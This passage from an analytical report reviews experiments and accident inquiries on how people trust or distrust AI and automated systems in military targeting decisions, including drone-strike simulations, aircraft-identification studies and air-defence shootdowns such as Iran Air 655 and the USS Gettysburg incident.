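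The U.S. Army tried a more realistic test with 22 of its drone operators. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave them target-identification software in the Army's flight simulator. The software was 90 per cent accurate for some operators and 70 per cent accurate for the rest. Its errors were false positives, and the operators had to verify each alert. The researchers expected a clear difference in trust between the groups but did not find one. Surprisingly, the most tired operators distinguished most sharply between the more and less accurate software. But the 22 operators were split by software and by three levels of fatigue, so each group averaged fewer than four people.

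## Experiments on AI advice about whom or what to strike

Several research teams have tested AI advice on decisions much closer to a strike, and their results seem to conflict. Students and online volunteers gave up their own judgement to follow a robot that was guessing. Israeli soldiers approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from software than when it came from a person, and software labels had no detectable effect on trainee officers in Australia. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the tasks and in what the researchers measured. Few of the teams reported how often participants attacked a harmless target.

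### Advice from a robot that was guessing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments framed as drone missions. Each participant saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had.

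A robot then gave its opinion. The participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Everyone did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right. The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes. It actually could not process images, and it disagreed with the participant half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right.

The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to get them to take the task seriously. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so always holding fire was not a safe choice.

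| | Students in the laboratory | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Confidence after keeping an answer the robot agreed with (0–100 scale) | up 16 points | up 16 points |
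| Confidence after keeping an answer the robot disagreed with | down 9 points | down 8 points |
| Confidence after changing an answer to match the robot | no real change | up 4 points |

When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all 12 trials, accuracy fell by roughly 9 points for the students and 12 points for the volunteers.

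The robot's form made little difference. Some of the students sat across from a life-sized humanoid and others saw it projected on a screen, with no detectable difference in how often they deferred to it. Online, people changed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 69 per cent with a talking machine that had cameras but no face, and 65 per cent when the same machine gave its verdicts only in a text box. Targeting software has no face either, and this result suggests that the lack of one would do little to keep users from deferring to it. People's opinion of the robot's intelligence mattered more, and those who rated its intelligence highly deferred more often.

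It is less clear that participants were foolish to defer. Someone torn between two answers should follow any adviser they believe is right more than half the time, and the students who deferred had an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who did not. The researchers suggest that people might have worked out that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty. But a student who is right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with an independent robot that is right 80 per cent of the time in four or five trials out of 12, so six disagreements would hardly stand out.

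Participants started with a wrong assumption about the robot's ability. The online volunteers rated its ability at the task well above their own, though they had little to go on except the robot's introduction of itself and one practice trial, in which it always agreed with them. This is automation bias, and new operators may make the same assumption about software they have just received.

The harm also depended on the robot's advice being useless. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the students', and they had still sided with it in 58 per cent of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 83 per cent. The experiment shows that people will follow a bad adviser when they cannot tell that it is bad, but it can't show that they would follow a bad adviser more readily than a good one.

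Holbrook and colleagues found that the robot talked people out of strikes more easily than into them. The odds that someone reversed a decision about firing were a little over twice as high if they had first said "enemy" as if they had first said "civilian". The researchers treat this result as secondary, but it is their most useful one for understanding false threats. They attribute it to a reluctance to kill even in a simulation. Real operators who fear missing an attacker may lean the other way. The paper does not report separately how often people fired on civilians, but the researchers have published their data, so others could work it out.

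Participants also could not check what the robot said, because the symbol was gone and they had only a faint memory of it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify threats, and they want researchers to repeat such tests with soldiers and more realistic decisions.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Aircraft recognition is closer to military work, and participants can see the aircraft for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in a journal in 2024, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to identify whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary.

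Participants began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. They then identified ten aircraft that had some features partly or wholly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After each answer, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep the answer or switch. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

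Participants switched 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on how much they had heard about AI, their answers to two quiz questions, and their experience with programming and with AI products. In their statistical model, people with the least background switched after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

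The curve is least certain where it falls. The model's published coefficients put switching at 16 per cent only at a knowledge score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score anyone reached, 0.86, they give about 19 per cent. The modelled curve peaks at about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most were in the range where more knowledge went with more switching. The raw averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample, so the decline is not purely a product of the formula. On this evidence, a short introduction to AI could still make army recruits more inclined to follow the machine's advice.

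A high rate of switching also does not by itself show bias. In the practice rounds, with every feature visible and no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, or 53 per cent, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by taking advice that is right only half the time, and it would be sensible to take it from a source described as well tested. Participants behaved somewhat like this. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

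An analysis in the paper's appendix gives better evidence that knowledge helps, because it looks at whether people switched in the right direction. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches that followed AI advice were corrections when their background in AI was low, compared with nearly 70 per cent when it was high.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

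The main analysis uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from what they saw. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These percentages are low partly because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

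Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, most of whom must have been close to guessing. Cadets still followed bad advice less often after the adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. They may have resisted bad advice because they could identify the aircraft themselves, rather than because they had learned to be wary of machines.

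Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. In the same statistical model, however, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the AI part of that explanation. The groups also differed in other ways, since the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before AI chatbots became part of everyday conversation. The result therefore suggests that training may help, but it doesn't show which training, if any, made the difference.

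The paper calls the cadets' trust "better calibrated" largely because they paid attention to testing. They switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent from one still in testing, and it made no significant difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The civilians treated the two kinds of adviser almost alike (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). In this experiment the description had no bearing on how often the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting a claim they could not check, although it is sensible to give a well-tested system more weight. They might have done the same with the Air Force's target-recognition program, whose estimate of its own accuracy was far too high.

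The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That count is hard to accept as a measure of aversion. If half of the cadets' 516 trials contained correct advice, the paper classes 229 of about 258 such trials as rejections. Cadets who could identify most aircraft unaided would already have been right in many of those trials, so the algorithm would have agreed with them and they would have had no reason to change their answer. The researchers seem to have counted keeping a right answer as rejecting the advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

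Neither aircraft study reports how often people mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, separately from the reverse error. The cadet study comes closer because it isolates wrong advice, but a cadet who followed that advice may have treated an enemy bomber as friendly or a friendly one as an enemy, and the study counts both errors the same.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

In the largest military experiment, participants tended to resist algorithmic advice rather than defer to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested how it affected strike decisions. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military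 Support*, they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when many civilians were likely to die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team had set out to learn whether military decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and doubts about who is accountable.

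The sample is far larger than in any other military test of this kind, and the participants belong to an army that has used such software in war. However, neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the effect, and he warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

The comparison with a human source can show that soldiers trusted software less than people, but not whether they trusted it too little or too much. Suppose human intelligence is right 90 per cent of the time and the software 60 per cent, and officers treat the software as if it were right 80 per cent of the time. They would approve fewer of the software's targets than of those from human intelligence, while still trusting the software far more than they should. To rule that out, the researchers would have to give participants some wrong recommendations and count how many they approved.

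A reviewer can also approve fewer strikes without getting better at spotting the wrong ones. The deferential reviewer in the worked example approved strikes on 17 hostile vehicles and 69 harmless ones. If distrust of the software led this reviewer to approve a quarter fewer of each, the totals would fall to about 13 hostile and 52 harmless. Seventeen fewer harmless vehicles would be hit, but 80 per cent of the approvals would still be wrong.

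The role of collateral damage has at least two explanations. People may be uneasy about letting a machine take part in killing civilians, and may become more so as the number who could die rises. The other explanation is that a person who expects more deaths should demand more certainty, whether the target comes from a human or a machine. Suppose officers think a target from human intelligence is 90 per cent certain and one from software is 80 per cent certain. Both pass when the officers require 75 per cent certainty, but only the human one passes when they require 85. The gap would then appear only in strikes expected to kill more civilians, even though the officers' opinion of the software had not changed.

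Expected collateral damage also excludes harm to the person targeted. If the software mislabels a farmer's truck on an empty road as a threat, the expected collateral damage is zero. Soldiers who behaved as they did in this experiment would be least suspicious of the software in that case.

A commenter on Schneier's post, citing tables in the paper, reports that vengeful feelings towards the adversary, conservative politics and being male were all associated with higher approval of strikes. This is second-hand, but it would fit the earlier finding that angry people mistake more harmless objects for guns. If it is right, officers' feelings affect how many targets they approve, whether a person or software proposes them.

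Surveys also provide evidence of caution among military personnel. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The West Point cadets leaned slightly against the statement that AI is more accurate than people, while the comparable civilians leaned clearly towards it. Opinions like these are a poor guide to behaviour, since Skitka's students rated their cockpit aid as less reliable than it was and then followed most of its wrong instructions.

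### What an explanation adds

The Israeli researchers conclude that "explainable AI" features, which show users what a recommendation is based on, reduce aversion and lead to more thoughtful evaluation. According to the same comment, scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data.

Explanations will help if soldiers reject good recommendations because they cannot see the reasons. But the gap in approval rates between software and human recommendations can close either because people approve more of the software's targets or because they approve fewer of the human ones. The effect on mistaken strikes depends on which of these happens, and on whether the explanation looks different when the recommendation is wrong. Romeo and Conti's review warned that an explanation may increase acceptance without improving decisions.

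The Kabul strike of 2021 shows how this could happen. If software had flagged Zemari Ahmadi's car, it might have listed three reasons: the car was a white Toyota Corolla, it had stopped at a compound linked to ISIS-K, and men had loaded it with heavy containers. The first was true, and the people watching the video would have agreed with the other two. An officer who checked each reason against the video would have become more confident in a strike that killed ten civilians.

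A more useful explanation would include any evidence that the target is wrong, or what is missing from the file. It might give the number of other white Corollas on the road that morning, or the fact that nobody had identified the second compound. An officer could also use the share of earlier flags with the same three features that turned out to be harmless, if anyone has recorded it. Neither account of the Israeli study mentions a test of explanations for wrong targets, so it is unknown whether such explanations would help soldiers reject a false threat or persuade them to accept it.

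### A camera mistaken for a rifle

An Australian Army study does allow an estimate of false threats. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission by controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. In each of 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared and eventually produced an object. The trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

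Half of the clips showed a rifle or a gun, and the other half showed a camera or a phone. The researchers added text labels like those of commercial recognition software. A third of the clips had a correct label, a third had an incorrect one and a third had none. Fifty-four trainees watched clear video, and the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the pictures had been too easy to read, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

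The trainees shot many harmless people. The researchers' model estimates that, when a man in military clothing came out with a camera, trainees held fire 32 per cent of the time in the clear video and 20 per cent in the blurred one. The figures for the phone were 86 and 74 per cent. The researchers attribute the errors to the camera's unusual shape, which they chose because soldiers and software both meet unfamiliar objects in war.

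Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to fire, because accuracy on the clear video was 96 per cent for withholding fire and 69 per cent for shooting. Those figures make sense only as shares of the choices the trainees made. On that reading, 96 per cent of their decisions to hold fire were correct, and 31 per cent of their shots hit someone harmless. With an overall accuracy of 78 per cent, this means they shot about 94 per cent of the armed people and 42 per cent of the harmless ones. The same calculation for the blurred video gives 90 and 53 per cent, and both results match the model's estimates for cameras and phones. The trainees had a low threshold for shooting, which is understandable in gunners told to protect their colleagues.

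The study's definition of a correct decision may have encouraged this. Trainees were briefed that civilians in the area carried weapons and told to fire only on positive identification of hostile intent. But the scoring treated anyone who produced a weapon as a correct target and anyone with a camera or phone as harmless. Some trainees may have judged the person's manner, as they were supposed to, and been marked wrong for it.

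Ignoring the labels was reasonable because they were wrong as often as they were right and so carried no information. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake. That distrust was warranted in this experiment, but it would have been algorithm aversion if the software had been right 95 per cent of the time.

The trainees' reports suggest that labels mattered more when the picture was poor. The share who said an incorrect label had negatively affected their decision rose from 34 per cent with clear video to 45 per cent with blurred video. The blurred round had only 27 people, so it could have missed a moderately large effect on decisions. Trainees also remained confident in their wrong decisions, so a commander would not have been able to use their confidence to judge which shots to question.

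### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What participants could check | What the researchers measured | Attacks on harmless targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory | Reversing a first answer | Not reported separately |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly hidden aircraft | Switching after advice | Not reported separately |
| Kahn and colleagues | Partly hidden aircraft | Following wrong advice | Not reported separately |
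| *Black Box Warfare* | Information about the target, in more or less detail | Approving a strike | Not reported in the abstract |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Video of the person | Right and wrong decisions to shoot | About 42% of harmless people in clear video, 53% in blurred |

Deference was greatest where people had the least evidence of their own. Participants who had only a fading memory to go on deferred to the AI in about 60 per cent or more of disagreements, while trainees who could watch a person for 20 seconds showed no detectable deference. The aircraft studies fall in between. This pattern fits the older finding that people rely too much on a machine when its output is hard to check. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them suggests this explanation without proving it.

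If the explanation is right, trust in a targeting system will vary from one target to the next. An officer who sees a sharp daytime video of a truck is in roughly the Australians' position. If the system instead gives the officer a name and a risk score, based on phone records that would take days to read, the officer is closer to the people who couldn't check the robot's advice.

In the robot, aircraft and Australian experiments, the advice was right about as often as it was wrong. This design produces many errors to study, but no armed force would knowingly buy software this inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. The experiments with cadets and trainees, like the older ones with students, therefore probably understate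 the danger in this respect.

The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the algorithm's, whereas an officer using a system like Maven sees the box on the screen from the start. Buçinca and colleagues found that procedures similar to the cadets' could reduce reliance on wrong advice, so the cadets' low error rate may be due as much to the order of events as to the cadets themselves. Deciding first does not always prevent such reliance, though, because the people with the robot also decided first.

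None of these experiments lasted long enough to resemble routine work. Participants made about a dozen decisions, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish their survey. Some of the Australians complained that the clips were too slow and lacked urgency. By contrast, some accounts from Gaza describe officers who cleared targets in about 20 seconds each. A person who checks the first ten recommendations carefully may check the two-hundredth far less carefully, particularly if most of the earlier ones seemed right, but these experiments were too short to test this.

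Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli soldiers behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. They may well have, since a soldier who knows that researchers are interested in AI and civilian deaths has an obvious reason to look careful. But scrutiny does not reliably prevent automation bias, and making pilots accountable did not significantly reduce it in the flight simulator.

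The experiments also left out the organisation in which such decisions are made. Rejecting a target in an experiment has no consequences for the participant, whereas an officer who rejects many may have to justify each refusal or fall behind a quota. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who set those procedures are responsible for the errors, even if each operator is unbiased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

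A direct test of false threats would not have to be very large. Researchers could give realistic software to half of a group of experienced officers and ask all of them to assess possible targets, including vehicles the researchers know are harmless. If officers without software wrongly approved 15 per cent of the harmless vehicles and officers with it approved 30 per cent, about 120 decisions on such vehicles in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would need more decisions if each officer made several, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Even then, the 2,015 people in the Israeli study would have been more than enough.

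## Investigations of air-defence shootdowns

Researchers cannot put a crew in real danger to see whether it fires on an airliner, but accident inquiries provide some of the missing evidence. Air-defence systems often record what each screen showed and which buttons the operators pressed, so investigators can compare the recording with what the crew remember. In the cases below, some crews followed a system that was wrong, one overlooked correct information on its screens, and one fired when the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had broken down.

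### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team reconstructed the shootdown from the ship's data tapes.

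The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Iran had moved F-14 fighters there about a week earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. American ships in the Gulf were also under standing guidance to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

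| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What the tapes show | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Aircraft at 900 feet | Detected it |
| 06:50 | 40 | Civilian transponder code | Announced an F-14 and sent warnings by radio |
| 06:51 | 28 | Climbing | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Passing 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
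| 06:53 | 15–16 | Still climbing | Began, late in this minute, to report a descent |
| 06:54:05 | About 9 | Above 13,000 feet | Turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | Missiles hit |

The F-14 label probably came from a single reading. Aircraft answer radio queries with codes in several modes. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent a Mode III code. Early on, one operator's unit briefly showed a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had set the unit to query aircraft at the airfield's distance and had not changed the setting as the airliner approached, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never reappeared, and the ship's main radar system never picked it up. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but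 nobody else in the room disputed the label.

Shortly before the ship fired, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was diving and speeding up, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed the reports to Captain Will Rogers without checking the altitude on his own console, and later told investigators he had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers was following the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, and the first report of a descent reached him 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

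Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure how events will unfold rejects information that does not fit and misreads the rest. This is plausible, but the two arrived after the hearings had closed and could not test it. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending. Investigators could not establish whether they reached that belief independently or got it from hearing the petty officer.

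Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. This claim goes further than the official report. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It displayed the right altitude and a transponder code consistent with an airliner, and the crew had to interpret them. Nobody on the Vincennes decided to distrust Aegis, so this is a poor example of algorithm aversion. The mistake even involved some automation bias, since the crew gave one stray electronic reading more weight than it deserved.

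Crowe and General George Crist, who led Central Command, disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and the crew would probably still have fired.

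If Crowe was right about that, the standing guidance did as much harm as the misread altitude, because it required an airliner to show it was harmless when its crew may not have known the ship was calling. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance. Crowe still placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon disciplined nobody, but planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. A memorandum attached to another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that an administrative censure Crist had reported did not stand.

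### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews accepted incorrect target labels. Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving the system. In one, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, explained why the software mislabelled the Tornado. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait on a path that took it towards a Patriot battery. The software compared its track with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Tornado met these criteria, which were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, although the battery needed to recognise only those Iraq might have.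 The jet also failed to answer the battery's IFF query, probably because of a fault.

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. They had roughly a minute to decide whether a missile was about to hit them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

Broad criteria amount to a low decision threshold, which is reasonable when most fast objects flying at a battery are missiles, but in Iraq very few were. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. Suppose every sortie had come within view of a battery, and the software had mistaken one in a thousand for a missile. Even if it had recognised all nine real missiles,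 41 of its 50 missile labels would have been wrong.

The operating mode and the training made crews less likely to catch such an error. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. But as Kahn and colleagues point out, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode in some of the incidents, and a person confirmed the shot at the mislabelled track. Crews had practised rote drills instead of judgement, and had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Later proposals for training tried to correct the reliance on rote drills.

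Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it, but the evidence behind that reputation was weaker than they may have realised. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of Patriot's wartime engagements. Even a perfect record against real missiles would not have shown how the software treated friendly jets.

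Jovchevski and colleagues present the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias, and write that the operators complied even though they had seen that some displays were wrong. It is doubtful that the Tornado case, at least, meets their own requirement of recognisable contrary evidence. Knowing that a system has faults is a reason to check a label, but it is weak evidence that a particular label is false, and the Patriot crew had little to check the Tornado's label against. The case easily fits the broader definition, which counts any unwarranted trust. Under that definition, the people who set the criteria and wrote the drills share much of the blame.

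### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American forces in Iraq, and its air-defence forces expected the United States to retaliate.

In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's accident investigators traced the error to a mobile launcher whose crew had failed to realign its radar with north after moving it. Bearings on the operator's screen were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport looked like something approaching the city from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. Procedure required him to hold fire unless he had approval, but he fired less than a minute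 after trying to report the target, and again about half a minute later.

The radar had detected a real aircraft, but the misalignment made its departure from a civilian airport, which was good evidence that it was harmless, look like an attack. Only someone with a correctly aligned picture could easily have spotted the error, and the procedure existed to bring such a person into the decision. Outsiders have reason to treat the account cautiously, since Iran was investigating its own forces. In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It blamed the operator's wrong assumptions and the senior officials who had left the airspace open to airliners while expecting an attack.

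### How the Army and the Navy organised trust

Patriot and Aegis automate much the same work, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army taught crews to favour the system's judgement, while the Navy taught them to favour their own. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer.

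The same manual states that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. Sailors who follow the manual will distrust the equipment but still shoot at a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. Scepticism about the equipment protects the people who might be shot at only if the crew holds fire when in doubt.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach rules out disaster, and the two records support this conclusion. The records cannot show which approach is safer, because that would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each service's crews had tracked under similar pressure and how often they fired. The manual is also weak evidence about the Vincennes, because it appeared three years after the shootdown and may reflect lessons from it.

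### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew had ejected. The second missed the other jet by about 100 feet. *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Air Force Times' account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

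The Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. An exercise with the group, planned for ten days, had been cut to two. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) recounts that the cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and that members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would return. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain.

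Several sources of information failed at about the same time. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. IFF was malfunctioning. A new watch had just taken over and did not know about the IFF fault, as The Washington Times (2025) also reports. The watch team thought all friendly aircraft had landed. When the jets appeared as "unknown", the team took them for anti-ship missiles.

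A crew that does not know its IFF is faulty will greatly overestimate the chance that a contact that does not reply is a missile. Suppose one contact in ten is a missile, the rest are friendly aircraft, and a working IFF gets no reply from 2 per cent of the friendly aircraft. A contact that does not reply then has an 85 per cent chance of being a missile. If a fault stops half of the friendly replies from appearing, the chance is only 18 per cent. A crew that believed its equipment was working could not tell the two situations apart from the missing reply alone.

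This is close to automation bias, since the crew trusted a machine more than its condition warranted. But Aegis never labelled the jets hostile. People made that judgement to explain an "unknown", partly because they believed no friendly aircraft were left that could account for it.

The investigators blamed the captain, Justin Hodges, as well as the circumstances. They concluded that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Task & Purpose quotes the investigation as calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and team beforehand. The Navy relieved him about a month after the incident. Other officers also had chances to intervene. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease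 fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

Accounts of the findings differ on how much equipment was to blame. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists several malfunctions that made the jets appear as unknown. The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but no faulty equipment. Passages from the investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, list the defects in IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the decision. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

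### Sorting the cases

| Case | What the equipment indicated | What the crew concluded | Main failure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code, plus one stray military code | Diving F-14 | Overrode correct data, mostly by not looking at it | 290 |
| Patriot, 2003 | Incoming missiles | Incoming missiles | Followed a wrong machine | 3 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Aircraft approaching Tehran | Hostile target | Followed a wrong machine, which people had misaligned | 176 |
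| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown contacts | Anti-ship missiles | Lacked working identification | 0 |

These failures call for different remedies. Teaching crews to doubt the machine might have helped with Patriot, but the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to look at the machine more. On the Gettysburg, the new watch needed to know what was broken. A general instruction to be sceptical does not cover all of these situations, and one officer could face each of them in a single deployment.

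All the crews also expected an attack, but that expectation alone does not explain the shootdowns. Crews in the Gulf and the Red Sea expected attacks for months, and on nearly all of those days they did not fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft. The day before the Vincennes shootdown, another American ship, the USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14, and nobody convened a formal inquiry into how its crew handled the encounter.

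### Hindsight and missing cases

Inquiries rarely cover cases in which crews correctly rejected the software's label and held fire, so they cannot show how often crews defer to the software. Suppose software mislabels ten friendly aircraft as hostile. If the crews catch nine of the mistakes and shoot down one aircraft, investigators will examine one case, in which the crew followed the software. If the crews catch none, investigators will examine ten such cases. Every case examined will show deference in both scenarios, even though the crews in the first rejected nine of the ten false labels.

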